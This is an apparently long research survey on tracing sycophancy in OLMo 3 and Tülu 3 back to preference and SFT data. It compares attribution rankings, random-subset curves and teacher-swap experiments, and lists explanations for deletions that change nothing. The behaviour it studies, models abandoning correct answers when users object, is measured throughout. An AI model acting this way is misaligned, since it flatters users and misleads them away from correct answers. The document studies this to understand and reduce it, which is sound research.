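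They took the half of the data that contributes most to sycophancy, described below, and trained one model on its 25,000 highest-weighted pairs and another on 25,000 random pairs from it. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the two models were equally sycophantic. They also tried 12 combinations of more aggressive settings recommended for LLS, and the highest-weighted pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with random ones. Deleting the 25,000 highest-weighted pairs from this half and training on the rest did not help either.

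The selection test is more informative than the deletion test because a model trained on 25,000 random pairs is still far from the maximum rate. A small group of strongly sycophantic pairs could still have raised the rate, provided that LLS ranked them highly. LLS also worked on Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure. The comparison is somewhat stricter than it sounds because the random pairs came only from those with positive weights, so they may already have been slightly more sycophantic than average.

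### What random subsets predict

Blank and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of different sizes from the same half of the data.

| Random pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% in the appendix, 35% in the text |

The two published figures for the last row differ without explanation. The lower one fits the curve better, since the rate had been rising by only about 2 points per additional 25,000 pairs. The appendix also labels the 20,000-pair run as a second run on 10,000 pairs.

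The curve flattens as the subsets grow, so deleting pairs from a large dataset has little effect unless the deletion is very selective. If the probe's ranking were unrelated to sycophancy, deleting 60,000 pairs from the whole dataset would leave about 96,000 in this half. On the curve, the rate for 96,000 pairs is just under 33%, which is 2 to 5 points below the rate for all the pairs in this half. If all 60,000 came from this half, 65,000 would remain, and the rate would be about 30%. These estimates are rough because the curve leaves out the other half of the data. Still, a fall of a few points is hard to distinguish from the usual difference between two training runs. Blank and colleagues do not describe a run with 60,000 pairs deleted at random, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

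Selective deletion could lower the rate much more, but only if it found most of the responsible pairs. The curve reaches 22%, about halfway between the rates of the SFT and DPO models, at roughly 30,000 pairs. If only 20,000 pairs cause the rise and their effect follows the same curve, a filter would have to remove about three-quarters of them to halve the rise. Removing half would lower the rate by only 5 to 9 points.

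The evidence that the cause is spread across the whole dataset comes from combining the curve with the two failed rankings, and it is only as reliable as those rankings. The curve alone is not enough. If 5,000 pairs caused all of the sycophancy, a random 60% of the data would still contain about 3,000 of them, and the average rate could follow the same curve.

Blank and colleagues conclude that more than 70% of the preference data could be removed without affecting sycophancy. This is true of their 75,000-pair run, but only because all the pairs came from one half of the data. A random 75,000 pairs from the full dataset would include only about 36,000 from that half.

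### A difference between the two probes

The probe that failed on sycophancy was not quite the one that had worked on refusal. Goodfire's probe used only the SFT checkpoint's activations. Blank and colleagues give a formula in which the DPO model processes its own responses and the SFT model processes its own. That difference has two parts:

$$v=\underbrace{\bar a(y^{\mathrm{DPO}};\mathrm{SFT})-\bar a(y^{\mathrm{SFT}};\mathrm{SFT})}_{\text{different texts, same model}}+\underbrace{\bar a(y^{\mathrm{DPO}};\mathrm{DPO})-\bar a(y^{\mathrm{DPO}};\mathrm{SFT})}_{\text{same text, different models}}$$

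The first part is the original probe, and the second is the change that DPO made to the model's activations on the same text, whether or not that change is related to sycophancy. The vectors for the training pairs all come from the SFT model, so nothing in them corresponds to the second part. If the second part is large, the ranking may favor pairs that resemble the overall effect of DPO, such as pairs with a big difference in quality.

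The second part could well dominate in this test, where the model answers with a single letter. The two models' sycophancy rates differ by 19 points, so the models may give the same letter in most cases. When they do, the first part is zero and only the second remains. For refusal, Goodfire's researchers kept only 150 prompts on which the DPO model alone showed the new behavior. Blank and colleagues describe averaging over their evaluation questions without such a filter.

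The direction is not arbitrary, because they checked several layers and chose the one whose vector had the strongest causal effect on sycophancy. But a direction that changes a model's behavior when added to its activations may still rank training pairs poorly. A repeat could use the SFT checkpoint for both sets of responses and keep only questions on which the DPO model gives in and the SFT model does not. Until someone runs it, the probe result is weaker evidence for a diffuse cause than the LLS result, which doesn't depend on the choice of direction.

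### Removing half the data by source

The pairs' effects differ between two large groups. About 125,000 pairs follow a recipe called delta learning, which assumes that a model can learn from the gap in quality between a strong and a weak teacher. In all of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from those written by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are the multi-turn pairs.

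Blank and colleagues trained one model on each large group. The GPT-judged pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1%, a rise less than half as large as the original. The delta-learning pairs alone gave the 38.1% (or 35%) in the table above, which is higher than the rate from the full dataset. Both runs discarded about the same amount of data, so the amount can't explain why the first lowered the rate by roughly 10 points relative to the full dataset and the second raised it. This is a successful removal test at the level of sources, but it removes half of the dataset and doesn't show which delta-learning pairs matter.

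They also swapped the teachers' roles in the delta-learning pairs, so the small model's responses became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and responses were unchanged, so the direction of the effect must depend on which teacher the training favors.

Like the swapped-pair runs in the refusal experiments, this run trains the model toward the opposite preference, so it overstates what the original pairs contributed. It also damaged the model. Accuracy on the full set of MMLU questions fell from about 58% to 39%, partly because 21% of the model's answers contained no readable letter. Nearly all of its replies in the sycophancy test were readable, so the 0.6% is not a formatting artifact. The model almost never gave in to plain objections, but it gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

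### Predicting a student from its teachers

A DPO model trained on chosen responses from one fixed teacher and rejected responses from another learns to distinguish the two teachers' responses. The reward that best separates them is $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers assign to response $y$. Blank and colleagues reasoned that the model should therefore pick up behaviors that are more common in the chosen teacher, including those that the training prompts never bring out. They approximated the effect on sycophancy by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates.

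To test this, they generated new responses to the delta-learning prompts with nine models from three families and trained students on those from 15 pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy ($R^2=0.76$). The model trained on GPT-judged pairs also fitted the pattern when its many teachers' rates were averaged. The table shows nine of the teacher pairs. All the students started from an SFT model with a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

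| Chosen / rejected teacher | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B / 0.6B | 5.3% / 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B / 1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
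| Llama 3 1B / 8B | 24.2% / 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The student doesn't simply copy the chosen teacher's sycophancy. With Qwen3 14B as the chosen teacher and the 0.6B model as the rejected one, the student's sycophancy rate was 36.5%, about seven times that of the more sycophantic of those two teachers. When the chosen teacher was Llama 3 8B, which is far more sycophantic than Qwen3 14B, the student's rate was 22.2%.

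However, the high $R^2$ depends heavily on one very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. The appendix lists 16 pairs, including the original one, and recalculating from its rates gives an $R^2$ of 0.77. Among the ten pairs without Qwen3 0.6B, it drops to 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The two pairings of Qwen3 4B and 14B show the opposite trend, with the student becoming more sycophantic when the slightly less sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses.

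Model size could also explain the results. In 14 of the 16 pairs, choosing the larger teacher raised the student's rate and choosing the smaller one lowered it. The sign of the log-ratio also correctly predicts the direction of the change in 14 of the 16 pairs, with different exceptions. The OLMo 2 pairs favor the sycophancy explanation, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing it raised the student's rate. The Qwen3 4B and 14B pairs favor size, or something that comes with it, such as quality. Testing more teachers that are large but not sycophantic would help to separate the two explanations.

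The results on Tülu 3 8B show more directly that the responses matter. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from its preference data, generated new responses with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and repeated DPO from the released SFT checkpoint.

| Tülu 3 8B model | Objections naming no option | Objections naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After the original DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
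| After DPO with new responses to the same prompts | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| After DPO on OLMo 3's preference data | 28.6% | 60.8% |

In Tülu 3, the original preference data slightly reduced sycophancy, while the new responses more than doubled it on objections that name no option. On objections that name a wrong option, every version of DPO lowered the rate by about 10 points. This fall is informative because Tülu 3's rate, unlike OLMo 3's, was not already at the ceiling and could have risen. The new responses seem to have made Tülu 3 more likely to change an answer when a user calls it wrong, but less likely to accept the answer the user proposes. This effect is narrower than a general tendency to agree, and it fits the finding that the training pairs don't reward agreement.

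### Other ways of learning from the same data

The rejected responses also contribute to the effect. Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT model on OLMo 3's preference data with six alternatives to DPO, all of which learn from both chosen and rejected responses. They also trained it with ordinary supervised tuning on the chosen responses alone.

| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Unreadable replies |
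|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

Supervised tuning produced 46% of the rise seen with DPO, while all six alternative preference methods produced at least as large a rise as DPO. The rates for IPO and APO-Down are hard to interpret because so many replies were unreadable, but ORPO had a similar rate with almost no unreadable replies. Because the methods used different learning rates and other settings, the table doesn't show exactly how much of the rise came from the chosen responses and how much from their contrast with the rejected ones. It does show that the rise isn't specific to DPO's loss.

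This also limits what an attribution method can detect from the chosen responses alone. If more than half of the effect comes from the contrast with a much weaker model, that part may not be visible in any single response.

### Whether sycophancy begins earlier

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three established tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, another model with public data and checkpoints. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion. ELEPHANT measures whether advice flatters the user or avoids challenging them.

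In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. The table compares their results for OLMo 3 7B with those of Blank and colleagues.

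| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections naming no option | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Objections naming a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Agreement with opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT (average) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The two studies' measurements are compatible. Every SycEval challenge proposes a specific wrong answer, sometimes backed by an invented expert or citation. On such challenges, both studies find that OLMo 3 gives in very often after SFT and that DPO changes this little. The large rise appears only when the user objects without proposing an answer, which SycEval doesn't test. For Tülu 3, both studies find that the original DPO stage made the model somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer, although its agreement with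 users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.

The 92% figure also makes preference tuning look less important than it may be. On the opinion test, a model with no tendency to agree would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues report that OLMo 3's SFT model reaches 85% of the final model's score, but measured from the 50% baseline, it has only 68% of the final model's tendency to agree. Most of the later increase comes from reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In one part of ELEPHANT, the model advises people whom an online community has judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the share of replies that validated these people's feelings from 74% to 88%, but lowered the share that accepted their account of the situation from 88% to 71%.

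The two groups disagree about what counts as the cause. Yang and colleagues ask how much of the final level of sycophancy is present before preference tuning, while Blank and colleagues ask how the level changes when the preference data change. A training stage can account for only a small part of the total and still have a large effect when its data change, as happened with the new responses for Tülu 3.

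Yang and colleagues also scored samples of the training data along a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. In OLMo 3, preference data scored slightly higher per example than SFT data (0.066 against 0.052), but the model sees 17 times as many examples during SFT. They infer that SFT exposes the model to more sycophancy in total, but note that the scores do not establish a cause.

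That caution is justified. No model was retrained without the high-scoring data, and the highest-scoring source for OLMo 3 consists of mathematical word problems about invented people, which are an unlikely source of sycophancy. Adding the direction to the model's activations increased sycophancy in its open-ended replies by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 3.4). The chosen responses in the delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs had nearly the same average score (0.069 and 0.061), although the retraining runs showed that the two groups have very different effects. Testing whether SFT data cause the sycophancy present before DPO would require removing or replacing a large SFT source and repeating SFT.

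### Sycophancy from deliberately bad data

Filtering can reduce sycophancy when much of the training data is plainly bad. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on their four half-harmful datasets, which contained biased opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to math problems. A language model scored the resulting models' sycophancy from 0 to 100, a broader measure than whether a model abandons a correct answer.

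Besides ordinary influence functions and their own concept-vector method, they tried two simpler scores. They derived both from their own method in steps. First, they dropped the correction for the rest of the data (the inverse of $\mathbf H$). Then they ignored how a change in the parameters carries over from one text to another. What remains is roughly the first score below, and leaving out its second term gives the other:

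$$\text{projection difference}=v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],\qquad \text{vector filter}=v^\top a(x,y)$$

Here $v$ is the direction for sycophancy, $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the response the model would have given before training. The first score measures whether the training response is more sycophantic than the model's own. A probe for preference pairs has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of $y'$, so it relies on similar simplifications.

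Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait scores, and training only on those examples raised them. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, both projection difference and Kowal and colleagues' own method did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on the opinion and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. On Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions again did worse than the direction-based methods, and the vector filter did well despite being the simplest. The insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment for the filters to remove.

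These experiments show that attribution scores can identify examples that affect sycophancy, but under much easier conditions than in OLMo 3. Half of the examples were bad by design, and many differed obviously from the rest. In OLMo 3's preference data, no known feature of an individual pair marks it as sycophantic. OLMo 3 also learns from ordinary chat responses but is tested on exam questions that it answers with one letter. Kowal and colleagues found that the simpler scores became unreliable when the training data and the test were very different, which may be another reason the probe failed.

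They also filtered ordinary post-training data, OpenAssistant conversations written by volunteers, but measured how "evil" the model became rather than how sycophantic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. About 2% to 3% of this dataset is toxic, so a filter has recognizable examples to find. Harm also increased with the amount of training data, so part of the benefit probably came from training on less data.

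## Explaining a removal that changes nothing

Deleting 60,000 preference pairs left OLMo 3 7B about as sycophantic as before, and stripping every bold marker from a set of SFT examples left the retrained model using bold text just as often. Such results have at least five possible explanations. The attribution ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or the test may be too weak to detect a real effect. The remaining examples may teach the same behavior as the deleted ones. The behavior may come from a diffuse signal, with no small group of examples contributing much. Or the starting model may already have had the behavior, and tuning only brought it out.

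Several of these can hold at once, but each predicts a different result for at least one further run.

### A wrong ranking

The simplest check is to delete the same number of examples according to a different ranking and retrain. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the documents in FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing factual answers to training text, then deleted the top-ranked ones and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest deletion size, deleting the documents ranked highest by the usual version of TRAK lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8%. Deleting those ranked highest after one change to the loss used to compute TRAK's gradients lowered it by 40%. Someone who had run only the usual version might have concluded that the facts hardly depended on particular documents.

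The change concerns tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients differ only in size:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

At $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is one hundredth the size of the other, so the examples a model has learned best can get some of the lowest scores. This could matter for refusal, because a tuned model is often very confident about the opening words of a refusal.

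If removing the examples picked by several different rankings doesn't change the behavior, the rankings may all have missed the same examples. A behavior with a visible marker allows a stronger check, because a researcher can find every instance without a ranking. Rosser and Lee did this with bold text, so a wrong ranking can't explain why bold text persisted after the removal.

A ranking can also fail a deletion test and still be useful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* mainly studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with one to seven billion parameters, the researchers deleted the SFT examples that EK-FAC ranked highest or lowest for abstention, or doubled their weight. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses in the same examples moved abstention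 in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had evidently identified prompts where a new response has a large effect, but rewriting can't show whether the original responses had contributed to abstention.

### A test that is too weak

A null result is more informative when reported with a confidence interval. Suppose the standard deviation across runs on identical data is 3 points, as in the earlier examples, and the average rates after targeted and random removal are equal. With seven runs per arm, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.5 points. If tuning had raised the behavior by 19 points, targeted removal could have lowered it by at most about a fifth of that rise more than random removal did. With one run per arm, the interval is ±8.3 points, and the limit is nearly half of the rise.

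Retraining with more seeds will distinguish an effect hidden by noise from no effect, because only a real difference remains as the interval narrows. Planting examples with a small known effect also shows whether the whole procedure can detect an effect of that size. Rosser and Lee's planted control is less useful here because its effect was so large.

The effect of a deletion can also depend heavily on when the model sees the data. *MathaMAGICal* reports deleting 1% of the text blocks from different windows of a training run, with 48 deletions per window. The standard deviation of the resulting changes in loss was 44 times smaller for the last window than for the first. If the noise stayed the same, detecting an effect 44 times smaller would take about 1,900 times as many runs. The effects of single examples are also hard to measure, so Li and colleagues needed 2,550 runs to test 50 of them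 in the *LoRIF* tests.

### When other examples replace the deleted ones

Suppose a behavior depends on two examples, A and B. The table compares a case where either example is enough to produce the behavior with a case where both are necessary. A 1 means the trained model shows the behavior.

| Training data | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither example | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
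| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Suppose examples A and B are each enough to produce the behavior. Removing only one of them from the full data changes nothing, but removing both stops the behavior. Each example therefore has a leave-one-out influence of $1-1=0$, although together they are the cause. A method that estimated leave-one-out influence perfectly would give both a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant example.

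Other definitions of influence avoid this by averaging over datasets that leave out other examples too. Heidari and colleagues show how the common definitions are related. Let $g_A(t)$ be the expected effect of adding A when every other example is present with probability $t$. In the two cases above,

$$g_A^{\text{either}}(t)=1-t,\qquad g_A^{\text{both}}(t)=t$$

Leave-one-out influence is the value at $t=1$, where all the other data are present. It is 0 if B can substitute for A and 1 if A and B are both needed. The Banzhaf value is the value at $t=\tfrac12$, and the Shapley value is the average over all $t$ from 0 to 1. Each equals ½ in both cases, so A gets credit even when B could have produced the behavior alone. Distinguishing the two cases, which neither value can do, is possible by training without A, without B and without both.

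If there are ten interchangeable examples and any one of them is enough to produce the behavior, $g_A(t)=(1-t)^9$. The leave-one-out influence of each example is still zero, and its Shapley value is 0.1. Its Banzhaf value is only 0.002, because a random half of the data almost always contains at least one of the other nine.

Removing an example can also have little effect when similar examples remain, even if none is an exact copy. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes simulated datasets with 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated ones. Deleting a point raised the error much less when one similar point remained than when none did. Adding similar points also enlarged the datasets, but deleting an isolated point raised the error more at every size. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) makes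 the same point about comparing average results across random datasets with and without an example. Near-duplicates of the example are likely to appear in both groups, which can shrink the measured difference.

### Predicting the effect of a group

Sums of individual scores can put large groups of similar examples in nearly the right order of effect, even though replacement might be expected to make them useless. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such sums with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, many made up of similar or highly influential examples, and retrained without each group. To their surprise, the predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small, sometimes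 by a lot.

Koh and colleagues also prove that this agreement can fail, and the models they tested were unusually favorable to it. They used regularized logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and the correlation rose with stronger regularization. Heo and colleagues ran a harder test on groups of very similar examples, with models that included small neural networks. The correlation between the ordinary sum and the retraining results ranged from strong to almost none. Adding their interaction term improved the correlation in every setting, by as much as 0.67.

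*Most Influential Subset Selection* gives an exact formula for identical copies in linear regression. If the data contain $c$ copies of an example, the effect of removing all of them, relative to removing one, is

$$\frac{A_{\text{all}}}{A_{\text{one}}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

where $h$ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted line toward itself. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.01, removing all ten has 11 times the effect of removing one, close to the simple sum. With a leverage of 0.09, it has 91 times the effect, because almost nothing else in the data determines the prediction there.

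*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that recomputing the scores after each deletion can still miss a group of copies, because another example can have a larger individual effect at the first step. If any one of ten copies is enough to cause the behavior, each copy's leave-one-out influence stays at zero until only one is left.

Deleting by similarity may therefore work better for chat data. A researcher can take the top-ranked examples, find everything that resembles them in wording, topic or source, and delete the whole group. If replacement explains the null result, the behavior should fall sharply, then return almost completely when the researcher restores a small part of the group. The search should include earlier stages of training, where Bhalla and colleagues found most of the fan-fiction examples their filter had missed.

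### Finding redundant examples

Redundancy can also make examples harder to find. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to measure this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. In one task, the model learned 50 made-up functions, each of which returns a constant. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per function, $N$, from 1 to 50, with different wording in each document. They measured recall, the share of a function's $N$ documents that a method placed in its top $N$.

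As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02 regardless of the number of documents, so harder guessing does not explain the decline. BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to averaging over all the tokens in a document, because only a few of them state the fact and the rest dilute the score. In one setting with 50 documents per function and many irrelevant but similar-looking documents, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using the log-odds loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall to 1.00.

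These results measure how well methods find examples, not the effect of removing them. Yu and colleagues deleted no documents in CATT. They compared each ranking with a list of the documents that state the fact, so recall does not depend on whether deleting one of those documents would change the model's answer. With 50 documents for the same function, the true leave-one-out influence of each may well be close to zero, and a method that estimated that influence perfectly could then have low recall. The FTRACE-TREX experiment involved deletion and retraining, but it used different data and did not vary the number of documents per fact.

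Poor recall can still be part of the reason a removal changes nothing. At a recall of 0.1, deleting the top 50 documents would remove only five of the 50 that state the fact, and the model could still learn it from the other 45.

### Diffuse signals and behaviors already present

Training on a random subset of the data helps distinguish replacement from a diffuse signal. Suppose any one of 50 examples is enough to produce the full behavior. A random tenth of the data would contain at least one of them 99.5% of the time, so a model trained on it should show the full behavior. If thousands of examples each contribute a little instead, a model trained on that tenth should show a much weaker version.

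A diffuse signal is harder to distinguish from a behavior that the starting model already had, because in both cases deleting a small group of examples changes little. Researchers disagree about which explanation is more common. Blank and colleagues argue that sycophancy in OLMo 3 comes from a diffuse signal. Their best evidence is that swapping the two teachers' roles in the same pairs almost eliminated it. Rosser and Lee think most of the behaviors they studied were already present in the starting model, and their best evidence is that training on coding problems alone brought them out.

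To compare the mid-trained model with the released SFT model more directly, Rosser and Lee cut responses off just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue them. For most behaviors, the two models continued in the same way. The exceptions were refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid, which suggests that SFT taught those two. The mid-training data already included the Tülu 3 dataset, which OLMo 3's SFT data partly reuse. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint from before mid-training, narrow training data reproduced the behaviors less fully.

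This evidence favors the view that the behaviors were already present, but Rosser and Lee point out that the coding examples might themselves carry faint traces of each behavior, which would also explain the coding-only result. Their runs used the answers already in the dataset. A more decisive experiment would generate new answers to the coding problems with two models, only one of which shows the behavior, and tune separate copies of the same checkpoint on each set. If the behavior appeared only after tuning on answers from the model that shows it, the answers would be carrying it. If it appeared equally with both sets, the starting model probably had it already.

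Both groups could be right, since they studied different behaviors at different training stages. The two explanations can also apply to the same model. Before preference tuning, OLMo 3 already gave in almost every time a user named a wrong option, but most of its tendency to give in to other objections appeared during preference tuning.

### What failed and successful removals leave open

A removal that changes nothing shows only that the model did not need the deleted examples, given everything else in its training. Those examples may still have played a role. In the two-example case, A produces the behavior by itself, but deleting A changes nothing because B is still there. Even a behavior that the starting model already had may need some tuning data to bring it out, though many different examples could do this.

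A successful removal also does not show that the deleted examples were the only cause. If a behavior needs two sets of examples, deleting either set ends it, so each would seem to account for 100% of the behavior, and the two together for 200%. Similarly, the 63% fall in harmful responses in OLMo 2 does not mean that the deleted pairs were 63% of the cause. Those pairs may have worked only in combination with other pairs, or with abilities from pretraining.

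### Choosing the next run

The table starts with the explanation that takes the least computation to check, since testing the starting model requires no training.

| Explanation | Distinguishing run | Expected outcome if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Already present | Test the starting model with an assistant-style opening, then tune it on unrelated prompts with answers from different models | The behavior appears whichever model wrote the answers |
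| Weak test | Add seeds, and plant examples with a small known effect | A difference from random removal emerges as the interval narrows |
| Wrong ranking | Delete the same number by another ranking or a visible marker | The behavior falls more than after random removal |
| Replacement | Delete the whole family of similar examples, then restore a small part | The behavior falls sharply, then returns almost fully |
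| Diffuse signal | Train on random subsets of several sizes, then replace all the responses with another model's | The behavior grows gradually with size and changes with the new responses |

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* deleted 2.5% of OLMo 2 7B's SFT data to test its effect on refusal, and the safety scores barely changed. Rewriting the same examples had a large effect, so the benchmarks can register a big change, though seed noise could still hide an effect of a point or two. The ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or the refusals left in the data may have made up for the deleted ones. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could have a judge rank the examples and then delete the judge's top 2.5%. If refusal fell, the original ranking was wrong. If it didn't, the researcher could test the second explanation by deleting every refusal the judge could find and then restoring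 a tenth of them. Testing the base model would show how much it refused before SFT.

Deleting 60,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs produced no measured change in sycophancy. The SFT model's low sycophancy rate on objections that name no option rules out that the behavior was already fully present before preference training. It is also unlikely that a few interchangeable pairs made up for the deleted ones, because 10,000 random pairs from the more sycophantic half of the data raised the rate by less than 2 points. The rate rose gradually with more pairs and changed greatly when the teachers were exchanged, and both results fit a signal spread across many pairs. The probe may also have ranked the pairs wrongly because of how it was built. Repeating the deletion with the SFT-only probe suggested earlier, and comparing it with several runs that each delete 60,000 random pairs, would test the ranking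 and show how small an effect the comparison can detect.
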